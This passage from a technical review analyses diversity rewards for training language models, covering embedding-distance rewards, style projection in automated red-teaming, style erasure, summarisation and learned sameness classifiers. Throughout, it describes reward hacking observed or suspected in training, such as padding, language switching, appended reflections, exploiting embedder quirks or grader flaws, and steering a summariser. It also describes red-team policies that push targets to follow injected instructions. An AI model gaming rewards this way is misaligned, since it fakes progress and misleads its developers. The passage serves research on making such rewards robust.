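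For the k-nearest rule, let k be 16. A prompt's nearest neighbours are more similar to it than the average item is, so suppose the outlier's 16 nearest neighbours have a similarity of 0.2 to it and an ordinary prompt's have 0.7. Each copy of the outlier replaces one of the outlier's neighbours at 0.2 with one at 1.

| Copies of the outlier already in the archive | Similarity under the average | Similarity under the 16-nearest rule |
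|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| 2,222 | 0.264 | 1.00 |
| *Ordinary prompt, for comparison* | *0.300, falling to 0.264* | *0.70* |

The outlier stops getting a higher reward than an ordinary prompt after 10 copies under the 16-nearest rule and after 2,222 under the average. The archive's size doesn't affect the first limit, but under the average the limit is always 22% of the number of prompts in the archive when the policy found the outlier. Hong and colleagues' instruction experiments produced 40,000 prompts each. With these invented similarities, a policy that found an outlier halfway through could repeat it about 4,400 times under the average before an ordinary prompt got an equal reward.

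The k-nearest rule has two weaknesses in practice. First, DiveR-CT scores prompts in batches of 256. If the archive is only updated after each batch, copies within a batch don't lower each other's reward, and a whole batch of them could earn the full reward once. Second, the rule stops the policy from repeating a text, but not from repeating its content with new padding each time. The derivation assumes near-identical copies, but in the earlier model of padding, two copies with different irrelevant text of equal length have a similarity of only 0.5. After sixteen padded copies, the next one would therefore still have a similarity of 0.5 and score better than an ordinary prompt at 0.7.

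### How much the change helped

Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that the repetition happened. They plotted the average embedding of each training step in two dimensions. Under the curiosity-driven method, the averages moved mostly in one direction, while DiveR-CT's covered the space more evenly. The length of the curiosity-driven prompts also stopped changing towards the end of some runs. Both patterns fit a policy that repeats an outlier, but averages can hide a lot of variety within a step, and the paper gives no count of the repeats.

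The table compares methods at similar success rates, where the success rate is the share of prompts whose responses a classifier judged unsafe. It reports mean distance and the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. The samples had 1,000 prompts, and the reported Vendi scores make sense if Zhao and colleagues divided by that number, so 0.123 would stand for about 123 different prompts. All values are averages over three runs, shown with standard errors.

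| Method | Archive items compared | Success rate | Mean distance | Vendi score (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven | All | 69% | 0.363 ± 0.008 | 0.084 ± 0.004 |
| DiveR-CT | All | 69% | 0.411 ± 0.012 | 0.117 ± 0.009 |
| DiveR-CT | 16 nearest | 69% | 0.391 ± 0.022 | 0.123 ± 0.012 |
| DiveR-CT | 1 nearest | 68% | 0.388 ± 0.013 | 0.113 ± 0.001 |

DiveR-CT clearly beats the older method, but most of the gain in the Vendi score (0.033 of 0.039) already appears in the second row, where the reward still averages over the whole archive. That part of the gain must come from DiveR-CT's other changes. The most important is that it only requires the response score to reach a threshold on average, whereas the older method maximises the score. This lets the policy optimise more for variety.

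Using the 16 nearest neighbours instead of the whole archive adds 0.006, less than the standard error of either value. Zhao and colleagues also added the 16-nearest rule to the curiosity-driven method. Its Vendi score rose from 0.083 to 0.102, but that comparison used different weights for the response score, and the difference is about the size of its error. The derivation is sound and most of the results agree with it, but with three runs each, they don't show that averaging over the whole archive did much harm in practice.

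The comparison is also weak because the same embedder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, supplied the reward and both measures in the table, so a policy that had learned to exploit that embedder would look diverse.

The mean distance in the table is highest when the reward averages over the archive. This is expected, because training with that reward directly optimizes mean distance, so mean distance is a poor test of the repair.

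### Tokens that distort an embedding

A policy might also find tokens that the embedder handles strangely. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched 40 embedders for such tokens and found 868 *sticky tokens*. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who trained the mathematics models.) Inserting several copies of a sticky token into one of two texts pulls their similarity towards a fixed value.

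The fixed value, u, is the average similarity between the embeddings of single tokens. A token counts as sticky if, for every pair of texts tested,

| similarity(text 1, text 2 with 8 copies of the token) − u | ≤ ε

where the tolerance ε depends on the embedder. The search first drops sentence pairs with a similarity above u, and tokens that the embedder can never receive from ordinary text. It then tries each remaining token on five sentence pairs and keeps the 2% with the strongest effect. Finally it tests those on all the remaining pairs, with the copies at the beginning, at the end or in random places.

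For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the search began with 23,699 tokens, of which 474 made the shortlist and 21 passed. Those 21 include an opening parenthesis, "h₂o", "gambia" and the marker the embedder puts at the start of each text. Across all 40 embedders, about 7% of the sticky tokens are special markers of this kind and 22% contain characters outside the standard English alphabet. Larger embedders didn't consistently have fewer sticky tokens.

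In all-MiniLM-L6-v2, u is 0.20 and ε is 0.087, so eight copies of a sticky token leave a text at a distance of 0.71 to 0.89 from the other text in the pair. If this also held for near-duplicates, adding the tokens would earn a large distance reward, because two copies of one answer at a distance of 0.1 would move to about 0.8. But Chen, Wang and colleagues validated the tokens only on pairs that started out less similar than u, and in those pairs the tokens brought the texts closer together. They did not test whether the tokens push near-duplicates apart.

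The effect would also depend on the embedder. In sentence-t5-base, u is about 0.8, so a sticky token would leave a text only about 0.2 from everything else. A policy would then lose reward on any pair that was already further apart than that.

If sticky tokens do work on near-duplicates in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, only a few answers in a group could get a higher reward by using the same token. The study's tentative explanation is that a sticky token draws every text towards one focal point, so answers that share a token would end up close to each other. An average over a large archive would keep rewarding such an answer for a long time, as it does any outlier, whereas the k-nearest rule would soon stop.

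The measured damage to ordinary uses varies between embedders. When the inserted tokens made up 10% of a text's length, sentence-t5-base's score on a search test fell from 28.6 to 13.7 with sticky tokens, but only to 28.5 with randomly chosen ones. For all-mpnet-base-v2, the closest relative of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in these tests, the score for judging sentence similarity fell from 83.4 to 73.2 with sticky tokens and to 74.1 with random ones. Since random tokens disrupt that embedder nearly as much as sticky ones, a policy would gain little from finding sticky tokens.

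Later work on anomalous tokens mostly concerns language models, not embedders. *Glitch tokens* are vocabulary entries that make a language model behave erratically. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives the usual explanation that these tokens were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the model. It also describes a 2024 study of 182,517 tokens in seven language models. *GlitchPatch* (2026) identifies glitch tokens by asking a model to repeat them, spell them and count their characters. A policy that can't repeat a token on request is unlikely to write it by accident, so its own glitch tokens are probably among the last it would find during training.

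### Whether training would find such strings

A program that searches for multi-token strings by optimizing against the embedder's output can move an embedding much further than ordinary text does. A policy trained by sampling doesn't run this kind of search, so it would have to find such a string by chance.

If the reference model writes "gambia" in one prompt in a million, and then repeats it with a probability of 1% each time, a string of eight has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A DiveR-CT run samples 512,000 prompts, so the string would almost certainly never appear, and the word itself would probably not appear even once.

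Training can, however, build up the string one copy at a time. In the examples that Chen, Wang and colleagues plot, the similarity changes gradually as they add copies. If one copy already earns a little more reward, training can make it common, which gives a second copy a chance to appear. Among the sticky tokens of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an opening parenthesis is the most likely to accumulate this way, because language models already write it often. Training can't build up a string gradually if only the complete string raises the reward.

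The KL penalty would do little to prevent stray tokens at the strength used in red teaming, for the reasons given above. But at β = 0.1, the value in the invented shades-of-blue example, a reward gain of 0.1 only offsets the penalty for a text that is 2.7 times less likely, and the penalty for even one stray token would usually exceed the reward it added. A gibberish classifier would probably catch eight parentheses in a row but might miss one or two. A limit on average gibberish would also let through a small share of prompts with all eight.

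Hong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues don't report a policy reaching sticky tokens or optimised strings, and neither do the papers on DQO and MoDA. Chen, Wang and colleagues inserted the tokens themselves and didn't train a policy. This way of gaming the reward is therefore only suspected for now, unlike the padded mathematics answers.

The most promising place to look for such tokens would be MoDA's run on distance alone, where no quality score constrained the answers. Counting the most frequent tokens in those answers would show whether the model had found outliers of this kind or was just producing incoherent text.

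## Style, register and persona: when a surface change counts

An unrelated exercise added after the answer doesn't help a user who asked about gold coins. A new tone or narrator is harder to judge, because some users and developers want such changes. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-team policy trained at OpenAI to vary the style of its prompts while keeping the goal of each prompt fixed. Under that reward, a policy would cheat by changing the content.

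### A reward for style

The policy is a model about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target is GPT-4 Turbo. A language model writes the goals or extracts them from an existing dataset, and each goal comes with a plainly worded example prompt. In training, the policy makes five attempts at each goal. After each attempt, it receives a message on whether the attempt succeeded and whether it was too similar to earlier ones.

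The reward multiplies four terms:

reward = success × similarity to the example prompt × diversity × length term

Only the first attempt gets the similarity term, and only later attempts get the diversity term, which takes five steps to compute:

1. Embed the example prompts for all the goals in the training batch.
2. Find perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same space as these embeddings (a standard procedure called QR decomposition does this), and make them the columns of a table Q. The space they span is the *goal subspace*.
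3. Remove the part of each attempt's embedding φ that lies in the goal subspace: remainder = φ − φQQᵀ.
4. Take the cosine between the new attempt's remainder and that of each earlier attempt at the same goal.
5. Subtract the highest of these cosines from one.

This is the nearest-neighbour form of the distance reward, applied to what remains of the embedding after the projection in step 3. The projection stops a policy from raising its diversity reward by drifting towards another goal in the batch.

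### The projection in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the batch has one goal, whose example prompt has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The policy's first attempt has the embedding (1, 0). Its component along the goal direction is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the part to remove is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48). Subtracting it from the first attempt leaves (0.36, −0.48). The table compares two possible second attempts.

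| Second attempt | Remainder | Diversity using whole embeddings | Diversity using remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28) | (0.21, −0.28) | 0.04 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.17, 0.22) | 0.40 | 2 |

The upper remainder points the same way as the first attempt's, so it gets no reward, while the lower one points the opposite way and gets the maximum reward. These are the only possible results when one dimension is left, but real embeddings have many more dimensions, so their remainders can form any angle.

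The cosine ignores the length of the remainders, so if most of an embedding lies in the goal subspace, a trivial change of wording can look like a large change of style. For example, two attempts that lie one degree from the goal direction, on opposite sides, have a distance of only 0.0006 before the projection but 2 after it.

The goal subspace also contains some style, because the example prompts have their own wording and tone. The projection removes more directions when a batch has more goals, whether or not all of those directions concern goals.

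### What the style reward produced

Beutel and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, the policy tries to make the target follow irrelevant instructions in third-party text, such as a web page. In the second, it tries to make the target violate a safety policy. The diversity figures below appear to be mean cosine distances before and after the projection. All values are averages over three training runs.

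| Task and training method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party text: single attempts | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 32% |
| Third-party text: distance between whole embeddings | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 42% |
| Third-party text: distance between remainders | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 35% |
| Safety policy: curiosity-driven method | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 69% |
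| Safety policy: single attempts | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 89% |
| Safety policy: distance between whole embeddings | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 86% |
| Safety policy: distance between remainders | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 79% |

The style reward gave the highest style diversity of the trained policies on both tasks, though its margins overlap with those of the whole-embedding reward. The reward optimises this measure, so the rise doesn't show that readers would notice more styles. For example, the curiosity-driven policy's prompts seemed diverse by the paper's measures, but Beutel and colleagues found them fairly uniform to the human eye.

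In the published examples, the style-trained policy often ends its later attempts with a casual remark or a sign-off such as "cheers!", while the request changes much less. The paper says the reward is for variety in "style or tactics". A new sign-off changes the style but hardly the tactic, so whether the policy was gaming the reward depends on which of the two the developers wanted.

The policy also padded its attempts with arbitrary text, which Beutel and colleagues report was an easy way to increase diversity. This is another case observed in training, although they give no count. Their remedy is the length term, which does not change the reward for attempts shorter than 100 units and roughly halves it at 200 or more.

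Halving may not be enough. Before multiplying, the method rescales diversity within the batch to

1 / (1 + exp(−5z)), where z = (diversity − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation + 0.1)

An attempt with z = −0.5 gets a diversity term of 0.08, and an average attempt gets 0.5. If padding lifts an attempt's diversity term from 0.08 to 0.5, the term grows more than sixfold, and the reward still more than triples after the length term is applied. Padding an already average attempt has to raise z to 1 just to break even.

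The paper also acknowledges that its results varied a lot between runs and were sensitive to the reward setup, and that a policy can succeed by finding a flaw in the automated grader rather than in the target. Beutel and colleagues have some anecdotal evidence that narrower grading questions make this less common, but they consider the problem unsolved.

The goals weren't really fixed on the safety task either. Success was the average of two scores, one for the specific goal and one for violating safety policy in general, and the trained model mostly optimized the second. According to the goal-specific grader, the models trained on sequences of attempts succeeded only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the model trained on single attempts. Some of the measured style diversity may therefore be differences in content that the projection missed.

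### Removing style so that only content pays

Most developers who use a distance reward want to reward changes in content rather than style. They could estimate the directions in embedding space along which style varies, remove them, and reward only the distance that remains.

In *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026), a language model rewrote short English texts in two ways. One version kept every fact but changed the style, usually at much greater length, while the other kept nearly all the wording but altered one fact. The embedder F2LLM-v2-80M placed the restyled versions at an average distance of 0.173 from the originals and the altered versions at 0.008. Under a distance reward, a model would therefore earn about 21 times as much for restyling a text as for changing a fact.

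The altered version was closer to the original than the restyled version was in 99.58% of 8,327 test cases. This is the same pattern as in the invented "navy" and "teal" example, but in real data and without any change of language. Some of the distance comes from length, because the restyled texts averaged 574 words and the originals 116. But the restyled version was still clearly further away in the quarter of cases where its length had grown least.

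To find the goal subspace, OpenAI needed only a list of goals. Finding a style subspace takes the same content in many styles, so that whatever differs within a set must be style. For content i in style m, the calculation starts from

residual(i, m) = embedding(i, m) − mean embedding of content i over all styles

and then finds the few directions in which the residuals vary most. This is how Lin and colleagues found the language directions described earlier, with translations in place of styles. They used 1,500 sets of translations in 15 languages, and removing the directions also helped with eight languages outside the sample.

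They also tested how much the matching matters. On Tatoeba, the translation-matching test, removing random directions gave 12.20, slightly worse than removing none. Removing directions derived from mismatched sentences gave 43.90, and using correctly matched sentences raised that to 47.85. Most of the gain therefore came from average differences between languages. Styles within one language probably differ less consistently, so matched texts may matter more for style. Accuracy on an English benchmark peaked at about 14 removed directions and then declined, probably because the additional directions also carried meaning.

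Language models can write matched texts in many styles. *StyleDistance* (2024) used synthetic examples covering 40 style features to train a style embedder meant to ignore content. A developer could use similar data to train an embedder that ignores style.

### Erasure on finished embeddings

A distance reward needs a method that works on finished embeddings, ideally those of all-MiniLM-L6-v2. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) tested that embedder and nine others with LEACE. This method removes all linear correlation between a set of embeddings and a label while changing the embeddings as little as possible. The label can be a text's language or its source, and the texts don't have to come in matched pairs.

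The table shows how often the closest text in a mixed collection was the other summary of the same court case.

| Embedder | Summaries to match | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | German and Italian | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | French and Italian | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| multilingual E5-large | German and Italian | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Wikipedia and LexisNexis, both English | 23.1% | 31.3% |

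Erasing language solved most of the problem for the multilingual embedder. It did little for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with German and Italian, presumably because an embedder trained on English captures little of what text in those languages means. Erasure can remove the distance that comes from language, but it can't add content the embedder didn't capture. A developer who expects language switching would do better to start with a multilingual embedder.

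The last row is closer to a change of register, since a Wikipedia article and a professional legal summary describe the same case in different ways. The gain is moderate. Fan and colleagues also applied the erasers to unrelated search and similarity tests and found no measurable harm. But in the main tests, they fitted each eraser to the same collection they tested it on. A policy in training keeps producing new text and can adopt a style the eraser has no label for.

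Kim and colleagues instead remove language information from finished embeddings with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each embedding from a small number of active units. They switch off the units that respond to particular languages. The gains were largest for languages with distinct scripts, the same languages that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 should handle worst.

### When style and content don't separate

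LEACE compares averages, so it can miss a style whose effect varies by subject. Suppose technical wording moves an answer about heart attacks by +0.3 along some direction and an answer about broken arms by −0.3 along the same direction. The average effect is zero, so LEACE removes nothing, but a policy would still earn a distance reward by switching register. The residual method would remove this direction, along with any difference in content that lies along it.

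*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports an experiment in which a classifier identified the unwanted attribute 88.0% of the time from the original embeddings and still did so 84.5% of the time after LEACE, where guessing would give 50%. Since LEACE blocks linear classifiers, this one was presumably nonlinear. A nonlinear method called FaRM reduced this accuracy to 53.7%, but accuracy on the useful label also fell, from 75.8% to 73.9%. These figures measure what a classifier can recover, and the effect on cosine distance may be smaller.

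Erasure also does damage when style and content are correlated in the data. If all the technical answers in the sample are about hearts and all the plain ones are about bones, removing register also removes the subject. Wibisono and Wang's (2026) method for separating style from content, in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, requires that any content can occur in any style.

They also show how hard it is to separate style from content. They wrote simple sentences that praised or criticised an item of food or drink, and embedded them with two published style embedders meant to ignore content. A classifier could still tell food from drink with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.96. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) removes content directions to make a model learn only style, but describes this removal as local and partial.

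Adeola retrained the embedder instead of subtracting directions from it. The average distance from the original was then 0.018 for restyled texts and 0.051 for texts with altered facts, so changing a fact now earned more reward than changing the style. But the restyled version was closer to the original than the altered version in only 29% of cases. The new embedder also treated missing details as a difference in content, so a policy might earn reward by leaving facts out. These results come from one small embedder and from synthetic texts that no human checked.

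### Applying the definition to hard cases

All these methods require someone to decide first what counts as style. Wibisono and Wang argue that the answer depends on the application. Changing a review from positive to negative, for example, changes what it says, even though sentiment is often classed as style. In their method, the user specifies what has to stay fixed, and everything else may vary. A distance reward instead needs a list of what should vary for each kind of request.

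A useful rule for writing that list comes from *MemBubble* (2026), which instructs a language-model judge to treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. The table applies this rule to four cases.

| Change | Surface change if the user wants | Real difference if the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| The same poem in another voice | Themes for a poem | A finished poem to choose from several |
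| The same medical advice in plain and technical language | To know what to do | One version for a patient and one for a doctor |
| The same argument from two personas | Reasons for or against a policy | Speeches for two characters in a play |
| The same joke in dialect | New joke ideas | A joke for a performer who speaks the dialect |

A plain-language version of medical advice needs checking sentence by sentence because it often drops details. If it leaves out a warning about a drug interaction, the advice has changed as well as the register.

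To check whether a change of persona also changes the content, one can remove the speaker and compare what remains. A nurse and a banker who both oppose a tax because it would raise rents give the same argument. If the nurse adds what she has seen on her ward, that is new evidence, so it is part of the content. One can check a joke told in dialect by retelling it in standard language. If the joke is still funny, the dialect was a surface change, but if it depends on a pun that works only in dialect, the dialect is part of the content.

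Removing the same style subspace from every answer would therefore be wrong for some prompts. MoDA's numbered roles raise this problem in practice. If "role 3" always produces poetic language, that may help with a wedding toast but adds nothing to a list of hypotheses.

### Whether a new voice is a new answer

Researchers disagree about whether a change in style or tone should count as a real difference by default. The instructions in *MemBubble* treat differences in style, tone and length as trivial, and two stories with the same plot but different character names as equivalent. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) asks human raters to include phrasing, tone and perspective when they judge overall diversity, and then to rate variety of format and style separately.

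The case for counting style is strongest when the user wants a finished piece of writing. Someone who has read a comic wedding toast may well want to see a solemn one with the same anecdotes. The two toasts are different under the benefit rule in *MemBubble* but the same under its remark about tone, so the instructions conflict for creative requests.

The argument against counting a change of style is that style is easier to change than plot, so if the reward is equal for a new voice and a new plot, a model will mostly produce new voices. Variety of wording is also less scarce than variety of content. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 language models on a scale where 1 means that answers from two models are as similar as two answers from the same model. The models scored 0.81 on a sentence-by-sentence comparison of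 content and 0.34 on a measure of shared word sequences.

For ideas, arguments and advice, the case against counting a change of style seems clearly stronger, because a user who gets the same idea in twenty voices still has only one idea. For finished creative work, style should count, but probably as a separate and smaller reward, so that a policy can't earn the whole bonus by retelling one plot in new voices.

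*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) builds such distinctions into a taxonomy of tasks and checks it in a study with 22 people. Some judged whether two responses were meaningfully different in general, and others used a definition specific to the type of task.

Automated judges also need an explicit definition of what counts as different. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) gave a language model pairs of hypotheses that differed in the first step of a causal chain. The model labeled 38% of the pairs different without written criteria, 83% with full criteria and 96% with criteria for each step.

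Qiu and colleagues also measured how much meaning and form count when readers judge similarity. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, first for overall similarity and then separately for meaning and form, with three ratings per pair. Overall similarity had a correlation of 0.71 with meaning after controlling for form, and 0.33 with form after controlling for meaning. Readers therefore treat form as part of what makes two answers different, but they give it less weight than meaning.

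The raters judged form mainly by layout. Their ratings correlated most strongly with the use of lists (0.59), then with length (0.41) and headings (0.39). Across 500 pairs, similarity scores from the embedder Qwen3-Embedding-8B had a correlation of only 0.14 with the use of lists and about zero with headings. This suggests that turning prose into a list would add little reward under that embedder, although readers would notice the change.

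The study didn't vary persona or register on their own, so it can't show whether readers would count the same answer from a new speaker as a different answer. One could test this by showing readers an argument and asking them to choose between the same argument from a new persona and a new argument from the same persona. Repeating the test with poems and jokes would show where their preference changes.

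## Comparing summaries or judged meaning instead of raw text

A developer who wants to reward only new content can change what the reward compares. Removing a style subspace corrects an embedding after the embedder computes it. The developer can also strip each answer down to its content before embedding it, or replace the distance with a second model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing.

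### Summarising before embedding

Each way of cleaning a text removes some surface changes and leaves others.

| Step | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Strip markup and cut text after the final answer | Formatting, exercises added at the end | Language, register, padding before the answer |
| Translate into one language | Language switching | Padding, register |
| Rewrite in a fixed neutral style | Register, persona, odd wording | Padding that has content of its own |
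| Reduce to the claims or ideas that answer the prompt | Most of the above | Whatever the summary keeps |

A simple program can strip markup. *Forty Shades of Blue* includes a variant of MoDA with this kind of cleaning. The variant's instructions told the model to begin each answer with a different word, such as "APPLE" or "BANANA", and the training code deleted that word before computing distances. Otherwise, the different opening words alone would have earned some reward.

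Reducing an answer to its ideas takes a language model, the *summariser*, which training leaves unchanged. A full procedure could look like this:

1. Strip markup and anything after the final answer.
2. Give the summariser the prompt and one answer, and ask for the ideas that respond to the prompt, in plain English and at most 30 words.
3. Embed the summaries and compute the distance reward from them.
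4. Score quality on the original answer, so that a pointless paragraph or the wrong language can still cost something.

The summariser should not use random sampling, so that identical answers get identical summaries. A 30-word summary fits within all-MiniLM-L6-v2's length limit, so the end of a long answer can affect the measured distance.

Comparing summaries requires generating one for each answer. MoDA's main Qwen run would have needed 240,000 summaries, because it sampled six answers to each of 10,000 prompts in each of four epochs. If an answer has 300 tokens and its summary has 30, the summariser processes as much text as the policy generates but generates only a tenth as much.

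### Three changed answers

Suppose a town asks for one way to reduce traffic in its centre, and the model being trained samples four answers. The first proposes, in English, charging drivers a fee to enter. The second proposes the same fee in Korean. The third proposes it in English and adds an equally long passage on the history of trams. The fourth proposes closing the high street to through traffic.

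All distances here are invented except the 0.29 between the plain answer and the padded answer, which comes from the earlier model of padding. The plain answer is 0.50 from the translation and 0.20 from the new idea. The translation is 0.65 from the padded answer and 0.55 from the new idea, and the padded answer is 0.43 from the new idea. The three summaries about the fee are 0.05 from each other because their wording differs slightly. Each is 0.35 from the summary of the new idea, since that idea makes up more of a short text than of a long one.

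| Answer | Mean distance, full text | GRPO advantage | Mean distance, summary | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee, plain | 0.33 | −1.22 | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Fee, in Korean | 0.57 | +1.49 | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Fee, padded | 0.46 | +0.23 | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| New idea | 0.39 | −0.50 | 0.35 | +1.73 |

With the full text, training makes the new idea less likely and the translation more likely. With summaries, only the new idea gains.

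The result depends on the summariser leaving out the trams. If they take up half of the summary, the padded answer's mean distance rises to about 0.39, close to the new idea's 0.41. A policy could learn to write padding that looks relevant, for example by presenting the history of trams as background to the proposal. It could also learn to steer the summariser with phrases such as "the key point is" followed by something trivial.

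When every answer in a group proposes the fee, the summaries differ only in the summariser's choice of words. GRPO still turns the small distances between them into full-sized advantages because it divides by the standard deviation. A developer can prevent this by counting small distances as zero or skipping the division.

Rewriting can also change the meaning. In Frank and Afli's paraphrase tests, three other versions of the instruction changed the embedders' scores by less than one percentage point. A summary discards much more than a paraphrase, so the summariser's instructions probably matter more. If the request is for a poem, they would also have to specify whether the voice counts as content.

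DQO, *ExTra*, DiveR-CT and MoDA embed text that the policy wrote, so their results can't show whether embedding summaries instead would stop padding or language switching. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) at least compares ideas. It trains a model to propose research ideas and rewards those that work when carried out. One version subtracted from the reward the Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens two texts share divided by the number that occur in either) to the previous epoch's ideas. The ideas generally became more effective during training, but not markedly more than without the penalty. Since this measure counts shared tokens, rewording an old idea would also have reduced the penalty.

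### Human labels for sameness

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) define sameness with the benefit-to-the-user rule that *MemBubble* also uses. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers themselves and trained a classifier, a version of the language model DeBERTa, on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100 pairs.

(An appendix gives 71%. Both places report an F1 score, which combines missed matches and false ones, of 0.811. On 100 pairs, that score is possible with 79% accuracy but not with 71%.)

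The benchmark sorts ten answers to a prompt into classes, one answer at a time. It compares each new answer with one random member of each existing class. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. The diversity score is the number of classes.

Classifier errors inflate this score when answers are alike. If the classifier wrongly separated equivalent answers 21% of the time, ten equivalent answers would form about two classes on average instead of one. The true error rate must be lower for near-copies, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers formed only 1.76 classes on average.

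Poor answers can also form classes of their own. The model with the most classes was the smallest Llama, with one billion parameters, at 6.74. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a score that includes quality:

utility = [(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)] × sum over i of pⁱ⁻¹ × new(i) × quality(i)

Here k is the number of answers, new(i) is 1 if answer i starts a new class and 0 otherwise, and p = 0.8 is the chance that a user asks for another answer. Quality runs from 1 to 10. Ten equivalent answers of perfect quality score 2.2, while ten different ones score 10. The smallest Llama scored 2.81 on this measure and the eight-billion-parameter version scored 3.76, though the larger model produced only 5.24 classes.

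### Training on judged difference

DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), a method from September 2025, turns these labels into a training reward. A classifier sorts the K answers in a response group into classes of equal meaning, and then

diversity of i = (number of other answers in a different class) / (K − 1)

reward of i = quality of i × diversity of i

In the example in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two gets a diversity of 2/3, and the other two get 1. (The paper's printed formula would reward copies instead, because it sets the classifier's output to 1 for equivalent answers, but the example is clear.)

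In the traffic example, a perfect classifier would score each of the three fee answers 1/3 and the new idea 1. Its advantage over distances between summaries is that small differences in wording would not raise the reward. But when all the answers in a group are equivalent, each gets a reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group even if some answers are much better than others.

The original classifier could process only 512 tokens. DARLING uses a new one, based on ModernBERT and trained on the same human labels, that can process up to 8,192. It agreed with 78% of the human labels on 100 held-out pairs, which are too few to distinguish this result from the original's 79%. GPT-4o and o1-mini matched the human labels less well.

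For mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labelled pairs of solutions as using different strategies or not, and a second classifier learned from those labels. The classifier agreed with Llama on 89% of 200 held-out examples, which doesn't show how well it agrees with people. Llama was also instructed to label two solutions as different if they shared a general approach but differed meaningfully in crucial intermediate steps.

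A group of eight requires 28 pairwise comparisons, which is practical with small classifiers. According to the paper, a large language model would take too much compute to use as a judge during training, although *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses one. Its judge sorts a whole group of solutions into clusters by main idea. The method first computes GRPO advantages from correctness, then gives more weight to correct solutions from small clusters.

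### Judged difference against new word sequences

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* compares the classifier with a reward for surface variety, which measures the share of an answer's four-token sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. It doesn't compare the classifier with an embedding-distance reward, so the results don't show which of those two is harder to game.

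The table covers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 real user prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4-turbo, adjusted for length. Before this training, the model's win rate was 31.9%, and it scored 5.28 classes on NoveltyBench.

| Reward | Win rate, with division by standard deviation | Win rate, without | Classes in ten answers, with | Classes, without |
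|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 52.6% | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Quality × new word sequences | 48.5% | 53.8% | 2.79 | 3.59 |
| Quality × judged difference | 51.6% | 55.2% | 3.35 | 5.49 |

Rewarding judged difference produced the most classes in both settings. In one, it produced 5.49 classes and preserved most of the variety the model had before training, while a quality reward alone removed more than half of it. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the number of classes rose from 2.95 to 4.26.

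Dropping the division mattered nearly as much as the choice of reward. It added 2.14 classes with the judged-difference reward but only 0.20 with the quality-only reward. The paper attributes this to the division enlarging small, noisy differences between rewards. Its main results compare DARLING without the division to ordinary GRPO with it, and dropping the division accounts for 3.8 points of DARLING's 6.4-point gain in win rate.

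The class counts are not an independent test, because the benchmark's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the one in the reward. A policy that exploited errors shared by both classifiers would look diverse. The mathematics results avoid this problem because they measure variety by whether any of many attempts is correct. These results are averages over four competition benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base.

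| Reward | Correct at first attempt | Correct within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × new word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × judged difference | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The 14-billion-parameter version gained 10.2 points over correctness alone within 128 attempts. The paper reports a gain of 1.9 points on the first attempt, but the figures in its appendix average to 3.9.

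Under the reward for new word sequences, the policy often wrote text in another language or added reflections on how hard the problem was. In the published example, it gives the final answer, 8, and then writes about which parts felt "fuzzy", what it learned, and how it would rate its performance. Language switching and adding text after an answer were therefore observed in training here too, though under a word-based reward. As with DQO's padded answers, the correctness check did not prevent these behaviors. These runs also had no KL penalty.

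Reflections of this kind shouldn't be judged a new strategy, so a reward based on judged difference should give them little credit. The better results are consistent with this, but the paper doesn't report how many such texts appear under either reward.

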